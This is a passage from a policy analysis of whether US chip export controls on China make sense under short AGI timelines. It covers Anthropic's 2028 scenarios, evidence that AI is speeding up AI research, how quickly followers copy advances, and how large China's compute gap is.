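| Long forecast | 10% | 35% | 65% |

Suppose that China replaces the missing chips at the end of 2035. If a quick control starts to matter at the end of 2027, the chance that AGI arrives between those dates is 55 per cent on both the short forecast (90 minus 35) and the long one (65 minus 10). If a slow control starts to matter at the end of 2030, the chance that AGI arrives between then and the end of 2035 is 15 per cent on the short forecast and 30 per cent on the long one. In this example, expecting AGI soon does not strengthen the case for the quick control, and it halves the case for the slow one.

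The result changes if China replaces the chips by the end of 2030. The quick control then has a 40 per cent chance on the short forecast and 25 per cent on the long one. Short timelines therefore favour denial most when denial works quickly and soon wears off. For someone who thinks China is decades from making its own good chips, the case for denial depends much less on AGI being near than the usual argument implies.

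### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is the fullest recent attempt to set both a date and a window. Anthropic forecasts a "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2028. It estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and argues that the United States and its allies could lock that in if they act now. It expects people to look back on 2026 as the year when America had its chance to break away.

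In the scenario Anthropic wants, Washington closes the gaps in its controls on chips, cloud access and chipmaking equipment, and makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy American models. China has no models comparable to the American ones of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and Chinese companies sell theirs only to a small group of autocracies. The United States uses AI to find and fix weaknesses in its own networks, and has more influence over Beijing, including on AI safety. Companies with a comfortable lead feel less pressure to release models before testing them properly.

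In the other scenario, Washington leaves the gaps in its controls open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. China makes up for the lag by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get further into critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere. Huawei and Alibaba fill data centres in poorer countries with older Chinese chips, which China can spare because it meets part of its own demand with American ones. Selling chips to China therefore reduces American market share elsewhere in this scenario. Anthropic recommends denying chips to China while promoting exports to everyone else.

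The paper gives no probability for either scenario, and it leaves out some obvious others. Washington might tighten the controls and still find China only a few months behind, because Chinese engineers use their chips well or because spies steal the models. It might loosen the controls and stay far ahead. Transformative AI might also not arrive by 2028. Anthropic describes only tight controls with a large lead and loose controls with a small one, so it assumes the link between controls and the lead that it needs to prove.

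### What would close the window

The paper says the opportunity may not last long, but it gives several reasons that call for different policies.

If the window closes because AGI arrives, controls matter most if they take effect soon, so controls on finished chips and cloud access matter more than controls on chipmaking machines. Only slower AI development would extend this window, so Congress couldn't extend it by passing a better law in 2029.

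China catching up would be a different problem. By Anthropic's own figures, Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, so China seems unlikely to catch up soon with its own chips. If the gap is widening, a year's delay does not by itself give China the lead, and the way to counter a slow catch-up is to control chipmaking machines. China could catch up faster by copying. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. The main defences against copying are better security and limits on distillation, though denying China chips would still restrict how many copies it could run.

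Washington might also close the window itself by loosening its controls. In Anthropic's second scenario, it either does this or leaves the loopholes open. A later government could tighten the rules again, but it couldn't take back the chips already sold. The best response is to make the controls hard to reverse, as the bills in Congress would, and this is about as useful to someone who expects AGI in 2032 as to someone who expects it in 2028.

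Anthropic's evidence fits this last reading best. Anthropic says the American lead in compute is large and growing, and that China stays close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying models. That is a good argument for keeping and enforcing the controls, but a weaker argument that 2026 is the last chance to do so, unless AGI is about two years away.

### Windows that keep coming back

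The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that Anthropic's paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Sceptics can add that such moments recur often. Amodei's forecast in January 2025 and Anthropic's in May 2026 both put the decisive AI about two years away. If every forecast is presented as a last chance to act, a government could tighten its controls each time and never find out whether it needed to.

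Repeated warnings can still be reasonable. If decisive capability has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, a forecaster is right to warn of it every year, even though it will take five years to arrive on average. The AI Futures Project has also revised its dates in both directions as evidence came in, rather than just postponing them each year. In 2025 it made them later, and in 2026 it made them much earlier.

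Supporters of denial also reply that a government doesn't need to be sure before it acts. It should multiply the chance that AGI arrives in the window by the chance that the control then saves the lead, and by the loss this would prevent, and act if the result is greater than the loss the control causes. If those chances are 10 and 20 per cent, denial is worthwhile if losing the lead would be more than 50 times as bad as the loss the control causes.

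This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but it can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. The one-in-five chance matters as much as the date, and an AGI forecast doesn't help us estimate it. The drawbacks of controls also recur with each new window. Five years of controls mean five years of lost sales and five more years for China to improve its own chips. Mowshowitz advises equal distrust of plans that fail if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and plans that fail if it doesn't.

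Anthropic wrote that decisions made in 2026 would determine the future of transformative AI. With less than four weeks of the year left, the United States has new limits on remote access but continues to license the H200, which puts it somewhere between the two scenarios. Anyone who now calls 2027 the last chance should explain why the chance did not end with 2026.

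## How to judge whether a lead in AI would be decisive

A deadline matters only if whoever is ahead when it arrives gains a lasting advantage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note on US technology controls, treats whether that would happen as the central question in the dispute over chips. Once AI can build its successors without human help, the leading developer might gain a decisive lead, or the effects might arrive gradually and give others time to follow. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect a decisive lead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang plays down self-improvement as another step in normal AI development.

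The leader can win in the way the argument requires only if AI speeds up AI research, and the speed-up widens a lead of months into a much larger gap in ability before the follower can catch up or copy. The leader then has to turn that gap into military, cyber or economic power while it lasts. If any of these steps fails, the leader may have little more than a better product.

### How a six-month lead grows

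Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. As Rhodium Group points out, AI developers have for years used AI to write code and run chips more efficiently, but "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without humans, is not yet possible. The size of a lead depends on how many times faster AI makes research.

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one and both improve at the same speed. The American developer's progress then speeds up when its AI becomes good enough to take over much of the research. The Chinese developer gets the same speed-up once its own AI reaches that level. The gap between them is easiest to measure in months of normal progress, meaning the improvement developers made in a month before AI helped them.

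If the follower continues at normal speed, it needs six months to reach that level. In that time the leader makes 18 months of normal progress if it moves at three times normal speed, or 60 months if it moves at ten times. The follower then speeds up too, so the gap stops growing but doesn't shrink.

This probably overstates the leader's advantage, because AI that is slightly too weak to take over research can still help with it. If the follower instead works at half the leader's speed while it catches up, it works at 1.5 times normal speed when the leader works at three times, and needs four months. When the leader works at ten times normal speed, the follower works at five times and needs about five weeks.

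| Leader's research speed | If the follower stays at normal speed until its AI takes over | If the follower works at half the leader's speed until then |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months of normal progress; 6 months behind on the calendar | Does not apply, as nobody has sped up |
| 3 times normal | 18 months of normal progress; 6 months behind | 12 months of normal progress; 4 months behind |
| 10 times normal | 60 months of normal progress; 6 months behind | 12 months of normal progress; 5 weeks behind |

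The gap equals the original lead multiplied by the leader's speed and divided by the follower's, so very fast progress doesn't widen a lead by itself. If both developers sped up tenfold on the same day, the follower would match the leader's current model in 18 days instead of 180. A lead grows only when the leader speeds up more than the follower, or much earlier. If the follower could never exceed half the leader's speed, perhaps because it had fewer chips, a leader at ten times normal speed would add five months of normal progress to its lead every month.

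The example also assumes that each developer speeds up once and then holds that speed. If every improvement in AI made research even faster, the leader would pull away more quickly. Cotra had this kind of compounding in mind when extrapolating to superintelligence within a year. But if the remaining ideas are harder to find, the leader will get less from each month of automated research, while the follower can concentrate on methods it knows have worked.

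### How much AI was speeding up research in late 2026

The best estimate covers only Anthropic, where METR's staff spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI.

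Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. (The scores rose 90 per cent faster than before, and 80 per cent of that increase is about 70 per cent.) If a Chinese developer got no such help, a six-month lead would be worth about ten months of normal progress. That is useful, but far short of the five years in the table. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on further acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

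When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR offers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The first explanation would weaken the evidence for self-improvement, but most of that evidence would remain under the second.

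In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to reach a threshold its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress". This means that capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already reached the threshold.

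OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish research tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures:

- On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March.
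- On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.
- Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over, so the agents may have improved by less than these figures suggest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' research judgement. Staff credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would rather lose 40 per cent of the team than three months' access to the best agents. The agents could be that valuable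 to a team without yet being able to replace it.

Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was taking over some parts of the work. But on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

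The two statements can both be true. If AI does a fifth of a project ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes about 1.2 times faster. Researchers would notice that every day, but it might hardly show in a trend of benchmark scores. Even if AI did four fifths of the work ten times faster, the project would go only about 3.6 times faster, because people would still spend as long on the remaining fifth. Google's position may also have changed between October and the end of November, or an executive may have spoken less carefully in an interview than people write in a safety report.

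The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. If this work took no human time and AI helped with nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Reaching 1.7 would require AI to speed up the work that people lead as well, which is plausible, or Claude's share to have risen further by October. This check depends on the accuracy of the 26 per cent figure, which is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

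AI progress may also have sped up for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found across the industry to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and first appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models explain the faster progress of 2025 well, but they explain less well a further speed-up at Anthropic that began more than a year after they appeared.

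### How quickly a follower can copy

Reasoning models also show how fast a follower can copy an advance. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, without publishing the method. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. The advance sped up the whole field, but the United States had it to itself only briefly.

Followers can copy a leader through distillation, published research, or theft. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which serve as worked examples that would otherwise take experts and many failed experiments to produce. The stronger model's owner can close suspicious accounts, but a follower can open new ones and spread its questions among them.

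Distillation has limits that matter if AI starts to do the research. A follower learns to imitate a model's answers, but not how the leader trained the model or what the leader will try next. The follower also needs access to the model. In October, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, and a Chinese developer could read the proofs but couldn't query the model that wrote them. If a company kept its best research model for its own use, followers wouldn't have the answers they need to copy it.

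A company that withheld its best model would also lose customers. A market-share strategy requires American companies to sell their best models widely, and every customer who can use a model can also help to copy it through distillation. A company in the middle of a rapid speed-up might accept the lost sales, because using the model for research could be worth more than selling it. This is one reason to expect distillation to close gaps less reliably in future than it has so far.

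Rivals can learn the leader's methods from publications or by stealing them. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few facts in a safety assessment could noticeably help a rival, a single leaking employee or hacked laptop could help it much more. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for a superhuman AI researcher. A rival that stole the model weights would close the whole gap at once, at least until the leader trained its next model.

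Copying shortens the lag, but when research is faster, a follower misses more progress in each month of lag. Suppose a Chinese developer can copy any American advance in two months. At normal research speed, the developer is two months of progress behind. If the American leader works at ten times normal speed, the same delay puts the Chinese developer 20 months of normal progress behind. Quick imitation would make leads worthless only if copying sped up along with research. It might, since a follower can use AI to reverse-engineer a rival's model, but this is harder if the leader no longer releases its models.

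### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI measures China's lag as the time between an American model first reaching a given score on its capabilities index and a Chinese model matching it. In January 2026, it calculated that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. Anthropic estimated in May that American models lead by at least several months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure but less precise.

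Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, seven months of progress adds about eight points.

These measurements compare released models, so they exclude any that either country keeps internal. If American companies hold back more of their best work, the real gap is larger than the measured one. Benchmarks may also make the trailing country's models look closer to the leader's than they are, because a developer can train its model on familiar kinds of test questions, and a model that has learned from a stronger one's answers may do worse on unfamiliar problems. The seven-month average is also 11 months old, and most of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI has happened since.

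China's lag in months can stay the same while the gap in ability grows. If American progress doubled in speed to 28 points a year and China stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow from eight points to 16. If the gap stayed at eight points at that speed, China's lag would fall to three and a half months. Judging whether the American lead is compounding therefore requires tracking the gap in points as well as the lag in months. A lag that grows in months while progress is speeding up would be the clearest sign that China is failing to keep up.

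### From better AI to lasting power

The country ahead in AI can use its advantage sooner in cyberspace than anywhere else, because it doesn't have to build anything. It could run thousands of copies of a model to search a rival's networks for weaknesses, and exploit those weaknesses within days. The rival can repair them, though, and if its own AI is only a few weeks behind, it will soon find many of them itself. The access gained in the meantime might last, however. An intruder who has got into a power company's network can install hidden ways back in, and repairing the original flaw will not remove them. Even a five-week lead might therefore be enough to do lasting damage, but it is much less clear that it would let one country dominate another.

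Military dominance over China would be harder to get, because China has nuclear weapons. The United States would need to stop Chinese missiles before launch or in flight. AI might design better sensors and interceptors very quickly, but factories would still have to build them, and soldiers would have to install and test them. A cyberattack on China's command systems would avoid that construction, but nobody could rehearse it on the real systems, and a single submarine that escaped the attack could destroy several cities. China might also respond before the United States was ready.

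The United States once had a lead in another technology that looked decisive, nuclear weapons. It alone had them from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely followed a stolen American design. That four-year lead was longer than any now measured in AI, and it didn't bring lasting dominance. People who think a lead in AI would be decisive can reply that a bomb does one thing, while superintelligence would help with nearly everything, including designing factories and negotiating with other governments. That difference makes the comparison imperfect, but whatever a superintelligence designed would still take time to build.

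Economic power takes the longest to gain from a lead in AI. Suppose that AI raises American growth from 3 to 10 per cent a year while China stays at 3 per cent. After one year, the American economy would be about 7 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and it would take more than ten years to double relative to China's. If American growth reached 30 per cent, doubling would take about three years. A lead of a few months is far too short for such a doubling in either case, unless the follower remains behind for other reasons, such as having fewer chips or robots.

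Slow adoption lengthens these times further. Companies have to change how they work, regulators have to give permission, and armies have to train people to trust new systems. AGI might do much of this work, as Scott Alexander argues, and a government at war would skip many of the usual procedures. Still, AI cannot make concrete set faster or run a five-year drug trial in a week. Anthropic fears a scenario in which China makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster, which would be impossible if the country with the best model always won.

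### What each answer means for chip denial

If followers can copy each advance within a few months, and armies and industries take years to use it, expecting AGI soon is a weak reason to deny China chips. Suppose the controls add three months to China's lag. American companies' lead in reaching AGI would grow by three months, but both countries would spend the following years putting it to use. Washington would do better to focus on who adopts AI well. It might still have other reasons to deny China chips, such as limiting surveillance.

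If leads compound, even a short delay is valuable. If the leader's research runs at ten times normal speed and the follower's at normal speed, each month that the controls add to the lead is worth ten months of normal progress. At the speed Lifland and colleagues estimate for Anthropic, each month is worth at most 1.7 months. The timing of the delay matters as much as its length, because a month that China loses just as American research speeds up is worth several months lost earlier. This is the strongest reason for short timelines to favour denying China chips. But it holds only if the controls slow China's research, and they might do little if China can steal the leader's model and has enough chips to run it.

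A lead in AI might also compound in the laboratory but turn into power outside it only slowly. The United States would then need to stay ahead for years after AGI, so controls that take years to work, such as those on chipmaking machines, could matter even to someone who expects AGI in 2028. People who support denying China chips and expect AGI soon often focus on finished chips, which makes more sense if the contest ends at AGI than if it continues.

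Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain, and nobody has yet seen a tenfold speed-up. A reader might give a 20 per cent chance to a tenfold speed-up that China doesn't share, and otherwise assume today's speed-up of 1.7 times. A month of delay would then be worth about 3.4 months of normal progress on average (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.7), with about 60 per cent of that coming from the tenfold case.

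## How to test whether chips are what limits AI progress

Withholding chips slows Chinese developers only if chips are what limits their progress. AI development also takes researchers, data, electricity and money, and more of one input helps little when another has run out. One test is to imagine giving a developer 10 per cent more of each input in turn. The binding constraint is the input that would improve its models most.

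Whether chips are the limit can differ between countries and change over time. A Chinese developer may be short of chips while an American one has chips waiting for a grid connection, and either may run into another shortage as soon as it solves the first. It also depends on what the developer wants the compute for.

### Training runs, experiments and agents

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers as separate inputs, since a shortage of any of them could slow progress. A company can move chips between these uses, and if it runs short, it will cut the use that matters least to it at the time. Outsiders may therefore see a new model released on schedule while research for the next one slows.

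The final training run may take a fifth or less of a programme's compute, according to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. A determined developer that is behind can usually find enough chips for it. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and Cunningham calculates that the run would have taken about 33 days. A run on the scale of Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, compared with about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. That 44-day delay would be an inconvenience, but a run ten times as large would take 16 months on the same Huawei chips, by which time the model might be out of date.

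A chip shortage's effect on experiments is less visible, because it delays good ideas without stopping any particular product. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can run a tenth as many experiments of the same size, or the same number at a tenth of the size, but the smaller experiments may not show what works in a large model.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at problems, was at first so cheap that chips hardly limited it. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, so several companies could build reasoning models for the time being. He expected this to end as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Chinese chips suit this work fairly well because most of it is generating attempts, which is much like inference. Cunningham estimates that a GB300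 does the work of three to five Huawei chips in inference but eight to ten in frontier training.

One reason for the difference is that inference often depends on how quickly a chip can read data from its memory. By that measure, Nvidia's B200 is almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese chips have been improving by about 24 per cent a year.

Inference matters most when AI models work as agents, because the number of chips then sets the number of workers. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI can match those researchers and needs about as much compute to run as it does today. A developer with a tenth of the compute would have a tenth as many. Serving today's customers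 takes much less compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, and Cunningham thinks these could plausibly handle all its current traffic.

A country could therefore match its rival's best model and still be far behind in how much work its AI does. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument and also predicted that Chinese models would catch up that year. They did not, but the argument about total compute doesn't depend on that prediction.

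### How long a tenfold gap delays a follower

Scaling laws describe how AI models improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach each of those levels. Amodei estimates that costs fall fourfold each year, but that figure includes gains from better hardware as well as better algorithms. Threefold a year is a more cautious figure for algorithms alone.

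The delay caused by a tenfold shortage of compute depends on these savings and on whether the follower also gets more chips. Training compute for the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute takes to reach the leader's current level.

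| Follower's compute | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 25 months | 20 months |
| Grows 4-fold a year | 11 months | 10 months |

The first row is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly saving. In the second row, the two kinds of growth multiply, so the follower's effective compute grows 12-fold or 16-fold a year.

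But the leader keeps advancing too. If both countries' compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, the follower reaches today's frontier in 11 months, by which time the leader is ten times beyond it. The follower stays 11 months behind for as long as the ratio of compute stays the same. If its compute doesn't grow at all, its lag starts at 11 months and grows by nearly seven months every year. The table is therefore the right measure if AGI is a fixed level, and the lag behind the moving frontier is the right one if relative position matters.

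Both calculations assume that new methods help the follower as much as the leader. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It attributes 88 per cent of efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. If a follower with fewer chips gains only 2.5-fold a year from new methods, the 20 months in the table become 30.

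The 88 per cent figure depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Later methods, such as reasoning, may give large developers less of an advantage.

### Whether better ideas can replace chips

A clever researcher can sometimes skip an experiment by working out beforehand that it will fail. If developers can replace compute with this kind of reasoning on a large scale, a chip shortage matters less. Anthropic argues that they can't, because finding better algorithms itself takes compute.

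Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input holds everything back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build it into a model of AI research:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, K its research compute and L its research labour. F combines compute and labour into research effort, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. The exponent φ shows whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant.

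A hypothetical example shows how much σ matters. A company starts with compute and labour equally important, and then AI gives it 100 times as much research labour but no more compute. With σ at 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. With σ at 0.5, it nearly doubles. With σ at zero, it doesn't rise at all, because the new researchers have no compute for experiments.

The model also gives conditions for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more chips. If σ is above 1, this happens when φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. Ideas would then get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

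Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek did between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper and researchers more expensive. They got two opposite answers:

- Counting research compute directly gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour are good substitutes.
- Counting the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers are then useless without more compute.

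The second method accounts for experiments needing more compute as the best models get larger. But the data can't show which method is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

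Later debate has not resolved this. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed the evidence in September 2026. They cite estimates that the returns to research effort, r, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. An r above 1 means that once AI does all the research, each improvement adds enough AI labour to make the next come faster. If r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

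Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether compute would hold back a software-only explosion. They think the limited data rule one out if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

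The argument for denial has a problem whether or not chips are what limits AI progress. If research depends on experiments that need chips, denial slows China's research, but a shortage of experiments also limits the American speed-up that was supposed to make a lead decisive. If labour can replace experiments, that speed-up is more likely, but China's researchers can make up for some of the missing chips.

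A Chinese developer with fewer chips but excellent staff can compete on ideas while people do most of the research. That becomes harder as AI takes over, because AI systems that do research run on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the company's inference compute can run. So once AI does most of the research, a developer with fewer chips also has less research labour.

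### What DeepSeek and its rivals showed

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model it released in December 2024, cost about $6 million. That figure left out research, failed runs and the purchase of chips, so it was misleading to compare it, as many people did, with the billions that American companies were spending. Based on press reports he could not confirm, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. The large American developers had perhaps two or three times as many.

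According to SemiAnalysis, whose figures Amodei used, DeepSeek's stock of chips included H100s, which the US government had always kept from China; H800s, which it had allowed until October 2023; and H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the export rules.

V3 contained real innovations. Amodei singled out how DeepSeek managed the memory a model uses while generating text, and its use of a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model processes each word. R1, the reasoning model that followed in January 2025, impressed the public more but was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed.

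Brookings took the view that a scarcity of chips had made DeepSeek efficient. Against this view, Amodei argued that the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. His argument is persuasive, but it limits what supporters of denial can learn from the case. If DeepSeek had plenty of chips, V3 shows neither that a developer can do without them nor that a shortage would have stopped it.

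Chinese developers' choices since then are better evidence. DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for part of the training. But nobody has established that this included pretraining, which needs the most compute. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs. LongCat, which was trained on Chinese chips, performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Chinese chips can therefore train a model of that quality, but companies with a choice seem to prefer Nvidia's for the most demanding training.

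Chinese executives also complain of scarcity. Anthropic quotes several who call compute a chief limit on their models and blame export controls, including one at a large cloud company who described the effect of supplying restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose these quotations to support its case, and executives who want to buy Nvidia's chips have a reason to stress how much they need them. But they also have a reason to keep quiet, because their government wants them to buy Chinese chips. Huawei's behaviour supports their complaints. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad.

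### How large the compute gap is

The most detailed recent measurement is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which uses satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so Cottier and Bye estimated each building's power from the size and number of its cooling units. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming four months between sale and use.

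The estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Huawei's chips do worse in large training runs than their official speeds suggest, so for training they probably equal less than 7 per cent of Colossus 2.

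The largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's Horinger campus is about as large as the record holder was 27 months ago. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at this pace, the largest site will then be about 35 times as large as Horinger.

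Comparisons between whole countries vary widely because they count different things. Pilz and colleagues examined where AI supercomputers were located in March 2025, using a sample that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares what the two companies produce. The Institute for Progress estimated how much new compute each country would get in 2026 if no American chips reached China.

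| What is compared | US advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers in each country, March 2025 | 5 times | Pilz and colleagues |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, November 2026 | 14 times | Cottier and Bye |
| Total compute produced by Nvidia and Huawei | About 25 times | Somala and Bye |
| New compute in 2026 with no US chips reaching China | 31 times | Institute for Progress |

America's advantage is much larger in new chips than in chips already installed, mainly because China's stock includes many American ones. China's smuggled chips alone may provide many times as much computing power as Horinger. Colossus 1, the record holder in March 2025, used 300 megawatts for 200,000 Hopper chips. At that rate, the 1.5 gigawatts that Nanos and colleagues estimate would power about a million. Huawei had also sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by March 2026, equivalent to roughly 690,000 H100s.

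Together these come to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. The sum is rough and leaves out chips that Chinese companies bought legally or rent abroad. But it suggests China already has enough compute for one developer of OpenAI's size, if it put nearly all of that compute into a single project.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. It argues that progress depends on how much compute a single project has, so China could catch up or even lead by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. That would mean taking chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and others that use them to serve customers. The chips would also be hard to combine for a single training run, because different makers' chips use different software and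 connections. It would be easier to split experiments, reinforcement learning and inference among them, because these need less constant communication.

### Electricity, talent, data and money

Electricity may limit AI progress in the United States more than chips do. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need two million chips, cost $200 billion and use 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expected companies to find the chips and money more easily than the power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also lists permitting rules and political opposition as obstacles. If American companies can't power all the chips they buy, withholding chips from China doesn't give those companies more compute.

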